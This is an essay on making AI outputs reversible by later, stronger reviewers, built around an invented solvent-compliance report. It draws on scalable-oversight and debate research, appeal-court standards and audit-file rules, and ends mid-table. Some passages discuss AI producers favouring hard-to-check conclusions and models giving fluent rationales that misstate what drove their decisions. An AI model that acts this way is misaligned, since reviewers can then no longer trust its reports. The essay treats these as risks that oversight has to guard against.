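# Designing AI outputs so that a more capable reviewer can overturn them

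## What it means to make an AI output open to reversal

An AI output is open to reversal when a later reviewer can find out whether it is wrong and, if it is, withdraw or replace it. The reviewer may be a court, an expert panel or a newer AI system. AI systems now produce legal, financial and scientific work faster than people can check it, and a more capable model usually follows within months. People will therefore act on some of that work before it is seriously reviewed. How much a late review can change depends on the reviewer's ability and on what the original system left for the reviewer to work with.

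In an invented case, lawyers for a company that distributes industrial solvents ask an AI agent which laws the company broke. The agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by opening files and using software, receives 600 pages of the company's permits, delivery notes, inspection logs and emails. It reports five breaches and adds that it found no others. The company pays a penalty and dismisses a site manager. A year later a stronger model reviews the report, which contains two mistakes. The third breach, storing more solvent than the permit allowed, never happened, because an amended permit on page 412 had raised the limit. The agent also missed a breach: the company reported a spill to the regulator four days after the legal deadline.

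The agent is the *producer*, the AI system whose output is under review. The later model is the *reviewer*, but a reviewer can also be a person or panel with more ability, time or information than the producer had. The *review budget* is the time, money or computation available for the review, usually far less than redoing all the work would take. A *reversal* is the reviewer's decision that an output was wrong and must be removed or replaced. Removing the third breach would be a correct reversal, while removing one of the four sound findings would be a false one. Anyone who makes reversal easier has to consider both kinds.

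### Four tasks for the reviewer

To reverse an output, a reviewer must notice that something is wrong, find the error, decide what is right, and replace the output. A reviewer can succeed at one of these steps and still fail at the next.

Current models are best at noticing errors, though unevenly. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested several AI systems on 100 errors planted in papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the weakest system, a paid reviewing service, caught 30. Pooling the general-purpose models' findings raised the total to 91, whereas running the same model again added nothing. The systems that caught more errors also tended to raise more issues overall, so someone has a longer list to sort.

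Scoring whether a reviewer has found where an agent went wrong is harder, because a long stretch of agent work contains many flaws that didn't affect the result. *ReplayRCA* (2026) addresses this by testing the reviewer's correction. The reviewer receives the full history of an agent that failed a back-office task for an online retailer, learns only that it failed, and must correct the decisive mistake with a single action. The same agent then continues alone from that point several times, and the diagnosis is judged by whether the agent succeeds.

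A reviewer may detect an error without having a better answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models reviewed their own answers to a set of objective questions. They changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their scores hardly changed. On a subjective rating task, they could barely tell which of their answers were wrong.

A reviewer can also be confidently mistaken. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, citing a theorem that did not apply. The answering model then changed 17 to 7. The weakest reviewer in the same experiments approved an answer of 6 where the correct one was 133, restating the faulty argument in polished language. More capable reviewers were better at choosing which answers to reject, but not at repairing them.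 A strong reviewer of the compliance report may therefore be right to strike out a finding and still write a poor replacement.

Replacement is partly an institutional matter. In the example, someone has to correct the regulator's file, reclaim the penalty and decide what the company owes the manager. *CARE* (2026) describes a system in which an outside frontier model reviews the conversations of a company's own customer-service model around the clock. The system deliberately separates flagging a conversation as suspicious from confirming it as a failure, and the reviewing model's judgement alone is not enough to publish anything.

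### Scalable oversight and debate

The closest body of research is on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful to check directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes its standard problem as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. The best-known proposal is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model judges between them. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. In consultancies with human judges, many mistakes came from advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

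Debate makes some judges more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on scientific and technological topics outside their expertise. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and consultancy produced no gain. Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

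Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a reason for this unevenness. Debate beat consultancy in three of their five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. The benefit disappeared when judges only summarised the critic's statements. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

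The reviewer of the compliance report is more capable than the producer, but it comes a year late, has thousands of other reports to examine and did not watch the work happen. Techniques that help a weak judge may do little for this reviewer, or even make its judgments worse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two advisers settle their differences step by step and present the judge with a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that strong judges can extract useful signals from the conflict itself. The comparison used only one pair of advising models, so the evidence is thin, but it is a reason not to remove disagreement from an output when the reviewer could use it.

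*CARE* gives some idea of what a latecomer needs. For each past conversation the reviewing model sees the dialogue, the calls to software tools and their results, the state of the customer's order, and the company policy that applied. A screening model first ranks the cases, so that closer analysis goes to a small part of the traffic. (How to rank outputs by the value of reviewing them is a matter for the section on uncertainty.)

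### Why not do the work again?

If the reviewer is the stronger model, it could read the 600 pages and write a better report without using the old one. The way the producer had written its answer would then hardly matter.

There is good evidence for this objection. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) compares models' answers when working alone with their answers after reviewing another model's attempt. When the stronger model of a pair reviewed the weaker one's answer, its final answer matched the weaker model's on 57.7% of questions, against 41.8% when it worked alone. Among the questions that only the stronger model answered correctly alone, it kept its right answer after review in cases making up 8.4% of all questions and lost it in cases making up 9.8%. In just over half of those losses, its final answer was the weaker model's wrong answer.

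Reviewing itself did not cause the loss of right answers. When models reviewed their own earlier answers in mathematics, they kept 467 of 468 such right answers, but they kept only 306 when they reviewed another model's answers. The other model's answers had less influence as the gap in ability widened. So for a single important report, the best review may well be a fresh attempt by a much better model that has not seen the original.

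A reviewer can rarely redo ten thousand reports, so it matters how much work checking them takes. Suppose that redoing a report takes 100 units of work and checking one of its five findings takes 2. With 1,000 units, the reviewer could redo ten reports or check every finding in a hundred. Real checks sometimes take more work than this. *Sherlock* (2025) measured systems that add a verifying step to a model's output and found that a single verifier could multiply the cost by up to 53.2.

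How easily a reviewer can check a claim depends very much on the type of claim. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a conservation law can sometimes rule out a wrong physics answer with little effort, and that several models could recognise valid answers to a genetics problem that they almost never solved themselves. For networks of electrical resistors, however, models that failed to reconstruct the problem also failed to check answers to it.

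The compliance report contains claims at both ends of this range. If the third finding names the permit it relies on, with its date, a reviewer can quickly check it against the permit register. To test the statement that there were no other breaches, the reviewer must reread most of the file. Checking a claim takes less work than redoing the analysis only if the producer has made the claim easy to check. Proof systems, in which one party argues for an answer and another inspects a small part of the argument, are the fullest application of this idea.

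Evidence may also disappear before a review. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and 8% of those that existed in 2023 were gone by October of that year. These figures don't cover company files, but an agent that looks up regulatory guidance or a supplier's safety data depends on such pages, and a company may well delete a dismissed manager's mailbox. The law may have changed too. A reviewer that starts afresh a year later can use only the records that survive, and it may apply the wrong rules unless somebody noted which ones were in force at the time.

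Even with the evidence intact, a second report that differs from the first does not show which is mistaken. Suppose the producer is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions (such as whether an incident was a breach), the reviewer is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. The reviewer alone is right on 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of questions, and the producer alone is right on 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. They therefore disagree on 14% of questions, and the producer is right in nearly a third of those cases. Always preferring the reviewer's answer would raise overall accuracy but also overturn many correct answers.

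Experiments show the same mix of gains and losses. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged which research recommendations survived errors in a simulator, then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

Some false alarms come from gaps in the reviewer's training data. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted 1,995 false alarms in reviews by a model other than the producer and attributed 187 to the reviewer's training data. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that some feature or tool of the producer's did not exist. The classification relied on keywords that nobody validated, so the share is rough. A model could plausibly make the same error when reading a year-old report that mentions software missing from its training data.

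These results favour having the reviewer form its own view of a claim before it sees the producer's, so that the earlier answer doesn't sway it. If the two views differ, the reviewer then checks the producer's sources and steps to find out why. Redoing part of the work is a good way to notice errors, but the reviewer still needs the original record to determine who made them.

### Contestability when the challenger is stronger

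An older idea in law and design research is that automated decisions should be *contestable*, meaning that someone can effectively challenge and change them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argued that such rights mean little if designers leave them until last, because people may lack the information they need to use them. Almada therefore argued that the means of contesting a decision should be a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

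Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe in *Designing for Contestation* how the Houston school district used a statistical system to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, end their contracts. The company behind the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this secrecy violated due process, because the teachers could not meaningfully challenge their dismissal without that information.

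Alfrink and colleagues (2023) describe contestability more broadly, as the use of human intervention to protect against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions. This takes place within a procedural relationship between the people affected and those who control the system. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, think this confuses defending a whole system with challenging one decision. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They also distinguish information that justifies opening a review from information that justifies overturning the result. This distinction leads to standards of review, which set how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may overturn it.

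In all these accounts the challenger is the person affected, and usually the weaker party. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes and found institutions denying responsibility, playing down harm and using the opacity of their systems as a defence. Lawsuits have a similar imbalance, because the defendant typically holds the key facts about design, training data and validation, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026).

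*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) builds the imbalance into a formal definition. An explanation function E meets the paper's condition if, for every decision d and every stakeholder s, the explanation E(d) leads to at least one available challenge, *given the capabilities of s*. Under this definition, the same report may be contestable for one reader but not for another.

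A stronger reviewer changes only some of these conditions. It does not need the permit rules in plain language, and it can follow a chain of evidence too complex for the site manager. However, it has no automatic access to the company's files, and it spreads its attention over far more cases. The manager knows that the permit was amended, because he applied for the amendment, and he has every reason to say so. The reviewer has no stake in the third finding and no local knowledge to make it look odd. A complaint from the person affected is therefore still one of the easiest ways to notice an error, even when a machine does the rest of the review.

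In an intermediate case, a professional challenges a tool while using it. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, discuss software that helps lawyers sort documents for litigation. They want the lawyers to question its predictions as they work, without having to rely on appeals afterwards. A reviewer who comes a year later has missed the chance to ask questions during the work, so the record must already contain the information that good questions would have drawn from the producer.

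Designing only for a strong reviewer is risky. If only a frontier model can detect that the third finding is wrong, the manager depends on someone else deciding to run one. Moreira and colleagues guard against this by including the success rate of the worst-placed stakeholder in their overall score.

### Reconstructing the work and understanding it

A reviewer may know exactly what an agent did without knowing why. *Auditability* means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions and decisions, both during the work and after it. *Legibility* means that they can understand those actions and decisions because the plan, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning appear in terms they can follow. The EU's AI Act treats the two separately. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, while Article 86 gives affected people a right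 to an explanation of the main elements of a decision.

In the compliance case, suppose an auditable log shows that the agent opened page 412, read it and moved on. The agent may have misread the date on the amended permit, in which case the error probably affects only the third finding. Or it may have taken every amendment in the file for an unsigned draft, in which case the other findings that rest on permits are also suspect. Without some access to the agent's reasoning, the reviewer cannot tell how much to reverse. A clear account of the reasoning is not enough either if there is no log to verify it against.

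A more capable reviewer can overcome poor legibility more easily than poor auditability. A strong model can work through thousands of lines of raw log that no lawyer would read, and may infer the agent's mistake from the pattern of its actions. But it can't recover the version of the permit that the agent saw if nobody kept it.

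## Deciding what a reviewer may overturn, and on what grounds

A reviewer who finds a flaw in an old report still has to decide whether it justifies overturning anything. US appeal courts apply different standards of review to different kinds of mistake by trial judges and government agencies, who usually know the facts better than the appeal courts do. The reviewer of the compliance report didn't see the work happen either, but it reasons better than the agent that did the work, so some of the courts' standards suit it better than others.

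### How US appeal courts divide the work

Appeal courts decide questions of law without giving weight to the trial judge's answer, because they can read a statute at least as well as the judge can and a statute should mean the same thing in every courtroom. In the compliance case, one question of law is whether an amended permit replaces the old limit as soon as the regulator signs it. The reviewer should answer this from the permit rules, regardless of the agent's answer.

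Findings of fact are harder to overturn. Under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeal court may set aside the factual findings of a judge sitting without a jury only if they are "clearly erroneous", and it must give due regard to the judge's opportunity to assess the witnesses. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1949 that a judge who chooses between two permissible views of the evidence has not clearly erred. Suppose the agent took the amount of solvent on site from the tank log, although a delivery note suggested a slightly lower figure. Under this standard, the reviewer would leave the agent's figure alone, even if it would have trusted the delivery note instead.

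Appeal courts review judgement calls, such as how long to give a party to produce documents, for *abuse of discretion*. They step in only when the choice fell outside the range open to a reasonable judge. The agent made a judgement call when it listed the storage breach first, as the most serious. A reviewer who would merely have preferred to list a missed inspection first has not found an error.

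Courts also disregard *harmless errors*, which made no difference to the result. If the agent misdated a delivery by one day and the alleged excess lasted a month, the reviewer can correct the date and keep the finding. But an error that is harmless to one decision can still affect another. The false third finding might not have changed a flat-rate penalty but might still have led to the site manager's dismissal, so the reviewer needs to know every decision that relied on the report.

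Parties normally have to object to a mistake during the trial to raise it on appeal, but courts make an exception for *plain error*. The committee notes to the *Rules of Civil Procedure* give four conditions: there was an error, it was plain, it affected substantial rights, and it seriously affected the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. People harmed by an AI system's output often see it only after someone has acted on it. If the manager never saw the report before he lost his job, his failure to object at the time should not count against him.

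Appeal courts generally consider only the evidence that the trial judge had. A reviewer of AI work should apply the same limit when judging whether the agent made a mistake, but not when judging whether the finding is true. If the amended permit had been missing from the 600 pages, the agent would have reached a false finding through correct reasoning. The reviewer should still withdraw the finding, but it would have no reason to suspect the agent's other reports.

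Finally, a court that finds a serious error can either correct the result itself or send the case back, which lawyers call *remand*. It usually remands when someone still has to find facts or make a choice that belongs to them. The reviewer can strike out the third breach directly, because the permit settles the matter. The late spill report may have to go back, because if the legal deadline runs from when the company learned of the spill, and the file does not show when that was, someone has to ask. The company has to decide whether to take the manager back.

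### Judging a decision by the reasons given at the time

When a reviewer rejects one ground for a decision, the decision-maker can often offer another. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, the federal securities regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it ordered the managers to give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. It based the order on principles that courts had developed for trustees.

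The U.S. Supreme Court held that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then defended its order on a different ground, its long experience of how managers can exploit a reorganisation. The Court would not consider this, because a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the record shows the agency relied on. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for the new reasons, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947. In this second opinion, the Court added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that a court need not guess at them.

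Justice Black, dissenting in 1943, thought the remand would only make the Commission use more words, and that demands for detailed findings could sink agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae". The result was the same four years later, so he had a point about the burden. But the remand gave the managers an order whose actual reasons they could attack, and it made the agency take responsibility for a policy it had previously attributed to the courts.

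The 1943 opinion kept the opposite rule for lower courts. If a trial judge reaches the right result for a wrong reason, the appeal court affirms it, because sending the case back to reinstate the same result would be wasteful. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that Congress gets similar latitude. An appeal court can supply a missing legal argument, but not a policy judgement that Congress entrusted to an agency.

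Both rules are useful in the compliance case. Suppose the agent's fourth finding, a skipped tank inspection, cites a regulation that had expired and whose replacement imposes the same duty. The reviewer can correct the citation and let the finding stand, but it should record the mistake because the agent may have used the expired regulation in other reports where the difference matters. Now suppose the company's lawyers defend the manager's dismissal by saying the skipped inspection alone would have justified it. The reviewer should not accept this, because nobody with authority to dismiss him weighed the inspection alone. The company has to make a new decision on that basis.

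Language models make the rule more important, since they can write a plausible new defence of almost any conclusion in seconds. A reviewer who accepts reasons composed after the challenge learns little about why the producer answered as it did. The producer's reasons therefore need a date and a place in the record before anyone acts on the answer. (Auditors work under comparable rules about late additions to their files, which the next section describes.)

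Article 41(2)(c) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes a general duty on public authorities to give reasons for their decisions. According to AlgoSoc's *Reconciling legal and technical approaches to reasoned and contestable administrative algorithmic decision-making*, the outline of a Dutch research project, this duty exists so that the person affected can decide whether to contest a decision and a court can review it. The outline adds that algorithms make the duty difficult to meet, because giving reasons presumes that somebody understands how the system reached its result.

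### When a stronger reviewer should defer

The usual justification for deferring to a trial judge on facts is that the judge watched the witnesses. It doesn't apply when all the evidence is on paper, and before 1985 several appeal courts held that they owed no special deference in such cases because they could read documents as well as any trial judge. The committee responsible for the *Rules of Civil Procedure* rejected this view in the 1985 amendment, which extended the clear-error standard to findings based on documents. The committee acknowledged the argument but gave more weight to stability and economy. It reasoned that more fact-finding by appeal courts would lead to more appeals and make litigants lose respect for trial courts.

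So courts defer both because the first decision-maker may have known more and because reopening decisions has drawbacks of its own. The first reason applies to much less when the reviewer is more capable than the producer. The reviewer should defer where the producer had a comparative advantage. If the 600 pages are still available, a stronger model has little reason to defer to the agent's inferences from them. It has more reason to defer on what only the agent observed, such as a supplier's webpage that has since disappeared, the output of a discontinued software tool, or a site employee's answer to a question.

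The reviewer should defer only to the agent's observation. If nothing in the log contradicts it, the reviewer can accept that the employee said the tank was full without accepting the agent's view that the employee was honest. A trial judge may have noticed a witness's manner, but when an agent has only exchanged typed messages, a complete transcript shows the reviewer everything the agent saw.

Even where the reviewer need not defer to the producer, its preference for a different answer is a poor reason to overturn the original. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate producer and a 95% accurate reviewer, always adopting the reviewer's answer would correct 95 errors in 1,000 questions but introduce 45 new ones, a net gain of 50.

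Now suppose the reviewer may reverse an answer only if it can name a specific mistake, such as a misread page or a wrong rule. If it finds one in 80% of the cases where the producer was wrong, and mistakenly thinks it has found one in 20% of the cases where the producer was right, it makes 76 correct reversals and 9 false ones, a net gain of 67. But if it finds a supposed mistake 80% of the time in both groups, the net gain falls to 40, which is worse than having no such requirement. The requirement therefore helps only if the reviewer is less likely to find a mistake where there is none. The reviewer in the earlier geometry example would have met the requirement, even though it cited an inapplicable theorem against a correct answer.

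### Finality and the triggers for reopening

The cost of reopening deserves separate treatment because it often grows with time. A year after the report, the company has hired another manager and the regulator has closed its file. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *L* the loss from leaving a wrong output in place, *F* the harm from overturning a right one, and *C* the disruption that any reversal causes. Reversal is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F* + *C*, which means when

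*p* > (*F* + *C*) / (*L* + *F*).

If *L* and *F* are both 10 and reversal causes no disruption, the reviewer should reverse whenever an error is more likely than not. If *C* rises to 6, it needs to be more than 80% sure. If *C* stays at 6 but *L* is 40, because the error has ended someone's career, the threshold falls to 32%. Nobody will know these values precisely, but they show why one report may need several standards. A reviewer could reasonably reopen the manager's dismissal on weaker evidence than it would need for a settled penalty.

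Stronger models also arrive every few months. If each release reopened every old report, nobody could safely rely on any of them, and whoever lost a review would have a reason to wait for the next model and try again. Given the earlier distinction between information that justifies opening a review and information that justifies overturning a result, a new model's disagreement is a good reason to review a report, but the existing result should normally stand during that review.

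The people affected by an output, those who relied on it, and the regulator should have the right to request that it be reopened. The organisation that ran the producer should also be required to reopen outputs when it discovers a fault that could affect many of them. Good reasons to reopen an output are evidence the producer never had, a specific allegation that would change the result if true, and the discovery of the same mistake in a related report. A reviewing model can search for all of these, but a person or body that is accountable for the consequences should decide whether to reopen.

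Changes to the producer can also trigger a review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies give notice when they update an AI system in a way that materially changes its decisions. Relevant changes include shifts in approval rates, the factors that drive decisions, the effects on particular groups, and the system's basic design. The proposal concerns future decisions, but an agency could also run the updated model on a sample of last year's cases. If the model decides them very differently, the agency has grounds to examine more of that year's cases.

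When a system that makes many decisions has a fault, cancelling them all can do more harm than the fault does. Caputo gives the example of an AI system that decides claims for millions of people, many of whom the fault did not affect. It may then be better to send the decisions back but leave them in force, although a court may have to cancel them if the AI systematically refused eligible people.

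A reopened case can also turn out worse for whoever asked to reopen it. When the *Chenery* case returned to the Commission, the managers argued that they should now receive their stock on equal terms. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the Commission's first error gave them no right to a favourable result. By the same logic, if the company asks a reviewer to remove the third breach, the reviewer may add the late spill report. Adding it makes the corrected report more accurate but may discourage companies from asking for a review.

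### Choosing grounds that are costly to review

Standards of review affect how people write decisions. Tiller and Spiller (1999), in *Strategic Instruments*, modelled agencies and courts that choose the form and grounds of a decision as well as its result. An agency can issue a general rule or decide a single case. A court can reject an agency's action because the agency misread a statute or because its reasoning was inadequate. These options differ in how much work they require from the decision-maker and from the reviewer, and both have limited resources. A decision-maker may therefore choose an option that takes more work in order to discourage review.

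For example, suppose correcting a policy it dislikes is worth 5 units of effort to a higher court. Checking the lower court's reading of a statute takes 2 units, so the higher court reviews the case, but checking whether an agency reasoned adequately across a 10,000-page record takes 8, so it leaves the case alone. A lower court that wants the policy to survive will therefore base its decision on the agency's reasoning, as long as saving the policy is worth the extra work.

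Smith and Tiller (2002), in *The Strategy of Judging*, tested the theory on federal appeals court cases reviewing Environmental Protection Agency decisions between 1981 and 1993. If the theory is right, judges should use grounds that are hard to reverse more often when a decision moves policy towards their preferences than when it moves policy away. Smith and Tiller compared the two groups of decisions directly and also used a multinomial logit regression, which estimates how different factors change the probability of each of several choices. The results supported the theory.

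Smith (2014), in *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, expected judges to follow their own policy preferences more freely in cases that depend on facts, because higher courts are less likely to review them. He used computer-assisted content analysis to measure how much each dispute concerned facts and how much it concerned legal standards, then used these measures to predict the outcomes of challenges to agency actions. Ideology had a stronger effect in highly fact-bound decisions and a weaker one in highly law-bound decisions. Fear of reversal may explain this, but it may also be that complicated facts leave more room for honest disagreement, and so for ideology to affect the decision.

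These studies concern judges who have policy preferences and know who may review them. A similar pattern could appear in an AI producer that has no such preferences and doesn't know who its reviewers are. If developers favour models whose conclusions reviewers rarely overturn, they will favour conclusions that are hard to check as well as conclusions that are right. The judicial evidence does not establish that this happens, but guarding against it takes little effort.

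The safeguard is to state findings of fact, inferences and value judgements separately, so that reviewers don't examine a conclusion too lightly because it was put in the wrong category. Rule 52(a) already requires trial judges to state findings of fact separately from conclusions of law. For the third breach, suppose the original permit allowed 10,000 litres of solvent and the amendment raised this to 15,000. The agent could have divided its finding as follows.

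| Kind of statement | What the agent would write | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of fact | The tank log for 3 March gives 12,000 litres. | Checks the log, or accepts the figure if the log is gone and nothing contradicts it |
| Reading of a rule | The permit in force allowed 10,000 litres. | Decides afresh, using the permit register |
| Inference | The company stored 2,000 litres too much. | Works it out again from the two statements above |
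| Value judgement | This is the most serious of the five breaches. | Asks whether the ranking was reasonable and who was entitled to make it |

In this form, the mistake is confined to the second row, and the inference fails because it depends on that row. If the agent had written only "inspection logs show excess storage", the whole finding would have looked like an observation, and a deferential reviewer might not have overturned it. The reviewer must also check the labels, since a producer can call an inference a fact. Reviewers also choose the grounds for their decisions, so a reviewer should divide its own decision in the same way for whoever reviews it next.

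### Warning signs in the record

Pressure to hide policy choices in factual findings is an old concern in labour law. The National Labor Relations Board decides disputes between employers, workers and unions. In 1968 Ralph Winter, later a federal judge, warned that strict review of the Board's legal interpretations would encourage it to pursue its policies through findings of fact instead. Board cases usually begin before an administrative law judge, who works within the agency but has some protection from its leadership. The Board can reject the judge's findings, and the losing party can then go to a federal appeal court.

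Listwa and Fuller (2019), in *Constraint Through Independence*, examined 294 holdings from 185 appeal court opinions issued between October 2013 and September 2018. In each holding, the court decided whether substantial evidence supported a finding of fact by the Board, a lenient standard that is met if a reasonable person could have reached the finding. The courts upheld 81% of the findings overall. They upheld 84% when the Board had agreed with its administrative law judge and 43% (13 of 30) when it had disagreed.

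In 22 of the 37 cases where a court overturned the Board even though the Board's judge had agreed with it, Listwa and Fuller concluded that the real problem was legal rather than factual, such as the Board applying the wrong test. Without mixed cases like these, the courts upheld 93% of findings when the Board and its judge agreed and 42% when they disagreed.

When the courts reversed the Board, it was rarely because they would have weighed the evidence differently. They looked for what Listwa and Fuller call "red flags", such as important testimony that the Board had ignored or a conclusion that it had not connected to its findings. In one case the Board attributed a finding on a central issue to the administrative law judge, who had written that he made no findings on it. The court could see this only because the judge had left a separate account. The court upheld the Board in all 36 holdings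 where it did not say in its opinion what the judge had found.

These figures don't prove that the judge's disagreement caused the reversals. There were only 30 disagreements, and the Board may overrule its judges mostly in cases where its own position is weak. Random assignment would separate the two explanations, which is why the experiment on veterans' appeals in the later section on testing is valuable.

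The mechanism is still plausible for AI work. A second model could read the company's file at the start, before the evidence ages, and write its own short findings. If it noted that page 412 raises the storage limit, the later reviewer would know where to look, even if the first agent had overruled the note. The second model must be different enough to make different mistakes, and nobody should edit its dissent out of the final record. A stronger reviewer could in principle find the page unaided, which courts often cannot do with technical evidence, but the note would still help if it had thousands of reports to examine and a small review budget.

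### Examining reasoning instead of paperwork

All these rules rely on written accounts of a decision. Caputo argues that US law came to depend on such accounts because courts could not judge the substance of expert work. Since Congress created the first modern federal regulatory agency in 1887 to oversee the railways, courts have increasingly asked agencies for records, reasons and replies to objections, and have checked those instead. This creates a lot of paperwork. A recent revision of the national air-quality standard for fine particles changed one number, but it took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

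The paperwork also shows only what officials say they did. An examiner who refuses a disability claim can write down reasons, but psychological research suggests that people often cannot report what influenced their judgement. Researchers can inspect a neural network in ways they cannot inspect a brain. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what information a model is using from its internal activity. Caputo suggests that this research might one day show whether a model really considered an alternative raised in a public comment, or whether its stated reason was a pretext. Courts could then examine the reasoning itself and drop some of the procedures that stand in for it.

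Caputo calls this possibility speculative and separates it from a more immediate proposal, *deference to audit*. Under that proposal, courts would presume that the technical side of an AI-assisted decision was reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored the system and obtained independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Both ideas depend on the cost of oversight growing more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Caputo accepts that if audit costs rise in step with complexity, the proposal would only add another layer of procedure.

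The strongest objection is that a view of the model's reasoning may be another unreliable account. As Caputo acknowledges, models can write fluent rationales that cite factors that did not drive the decision. Interpretability does not yet solve this, because current methods give limited insight into large models and researchers still disagree about when the results are meaningful. A judge could not check these results directly. In Caputo's account, courts would verify that experts had carried out and reviewed the analysis properly, so they would still be reviewing paperwork.

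His more practical answer is to tie each explanation to evidence in the record, check the citations, and test whether the factors a system names change its decisions in similar cases. None of this requires reading a network's internal activity. It would also quickly expose the error in the third finding, because the permit register contradicts the limit the agent relied on.

Deference to an audit suits generalist judges, who cannot assess a model's work themselves, but a more capable reviewer often can. A good audit of the compliance agent might reasonably lead the reviewer to sample fewer of the agent's reports, but it should not stop the reviewer from overturning the third finding after reading page 412. Access to the agent's actual reasoning would be most useful for value judgements, such as the ranking of the breaches, where no document in the file can show that the agent was wrong.

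## Keeping a record from which the work can be rebuilt

A reviewer can apply these standards only to material that somebody kept. Financial auditors have the same problem, because a regulator or another firm may open an audit file years after the people who compiled it have moved on. An international standard, ISA 230, specifies what the file must contain. The UK version is *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), issued by the country's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC).

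### The auditor's file

The file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the auditors did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions on significant matters. "Experienced" here means having practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing, its rules, and the client's business and industry. The file therefore need not explain what a delivery note is, but it can't depend on anyone's memory. Auditors may clarify the file orally, but what they say does not adequately support a conclusion on its own.

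Auditors must also identify the items they tested, so that somebody else can find them. For a sample of shipping reports, the FRC standard suggests recording the source, the starting point and the interval, such as every 125th report from number 12345. They also record who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

Auditors have to write all this promptly, because documentation prepared after the work is likely to be less accurate. In the UK, they have 60 days from the date of their report to assemble the final file. They may sort papers and add cross-references during that time, but may not run new tests or draw new conclusions.

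The more a conclusion depends on professional judgement, the more explanation it needs. For example, auditors may need to explain why they accepted a document as authentic after doubting it. If the compliance agent took the amended permit for an unsigned draft, its reasons belong in the record.

Auditors who find information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter must document how they dealt with it. This rule would be especially useful for AI outputs. The permit on page 412 conflicts with the third finding, so an agent following the rule would have had to explain why the higher limit did not apply. It might have noticed its mistake while doing so. If not, the reviewer would at least have found the page number beside the finding. But the rule doesn't help when the agent never notices the conflict.

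Once the file is complete, nobody may delete anything from it until the retention period ends, ordinarily at least five years after the report. Auditors can still add material, but they must record why and when they added it, and who made and reviewed the change. A later reader can therefore distinguish the original grounds for a conclusion from those added later, a distinction the *Chenery* rule depends on.

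The standard lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. This is reasonable when people have to read the file, but an AI reviewer can read far more, and a mistake may appear only in an early note. The record of an AI output should therefore keep more than an audit file does. It also needs a short index, like the cross-referenced summary the standard recommends for large audits, so that people can use it too.

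### What the record of an AI output needs

A capable reviewer who has never seen the case should be able to work out what the AI agent did, as the auditors' test requires, and also run the work again. The table lists what this requires, with invented entries for the compliance report. *System instructions* are the standing directions that a developer or customer gives a model before it starts work.

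| Item | What the reviewer cannot do without it | In the compliance case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs | Tell whether the agent overlooked evidence or never received it | The lawyers' question and the 600 pages as delivered, including illegible scans |
| System instructions | Separate the agent's mistakes from mistakes in its directions | An instruction to report only breaches that carry a fine |
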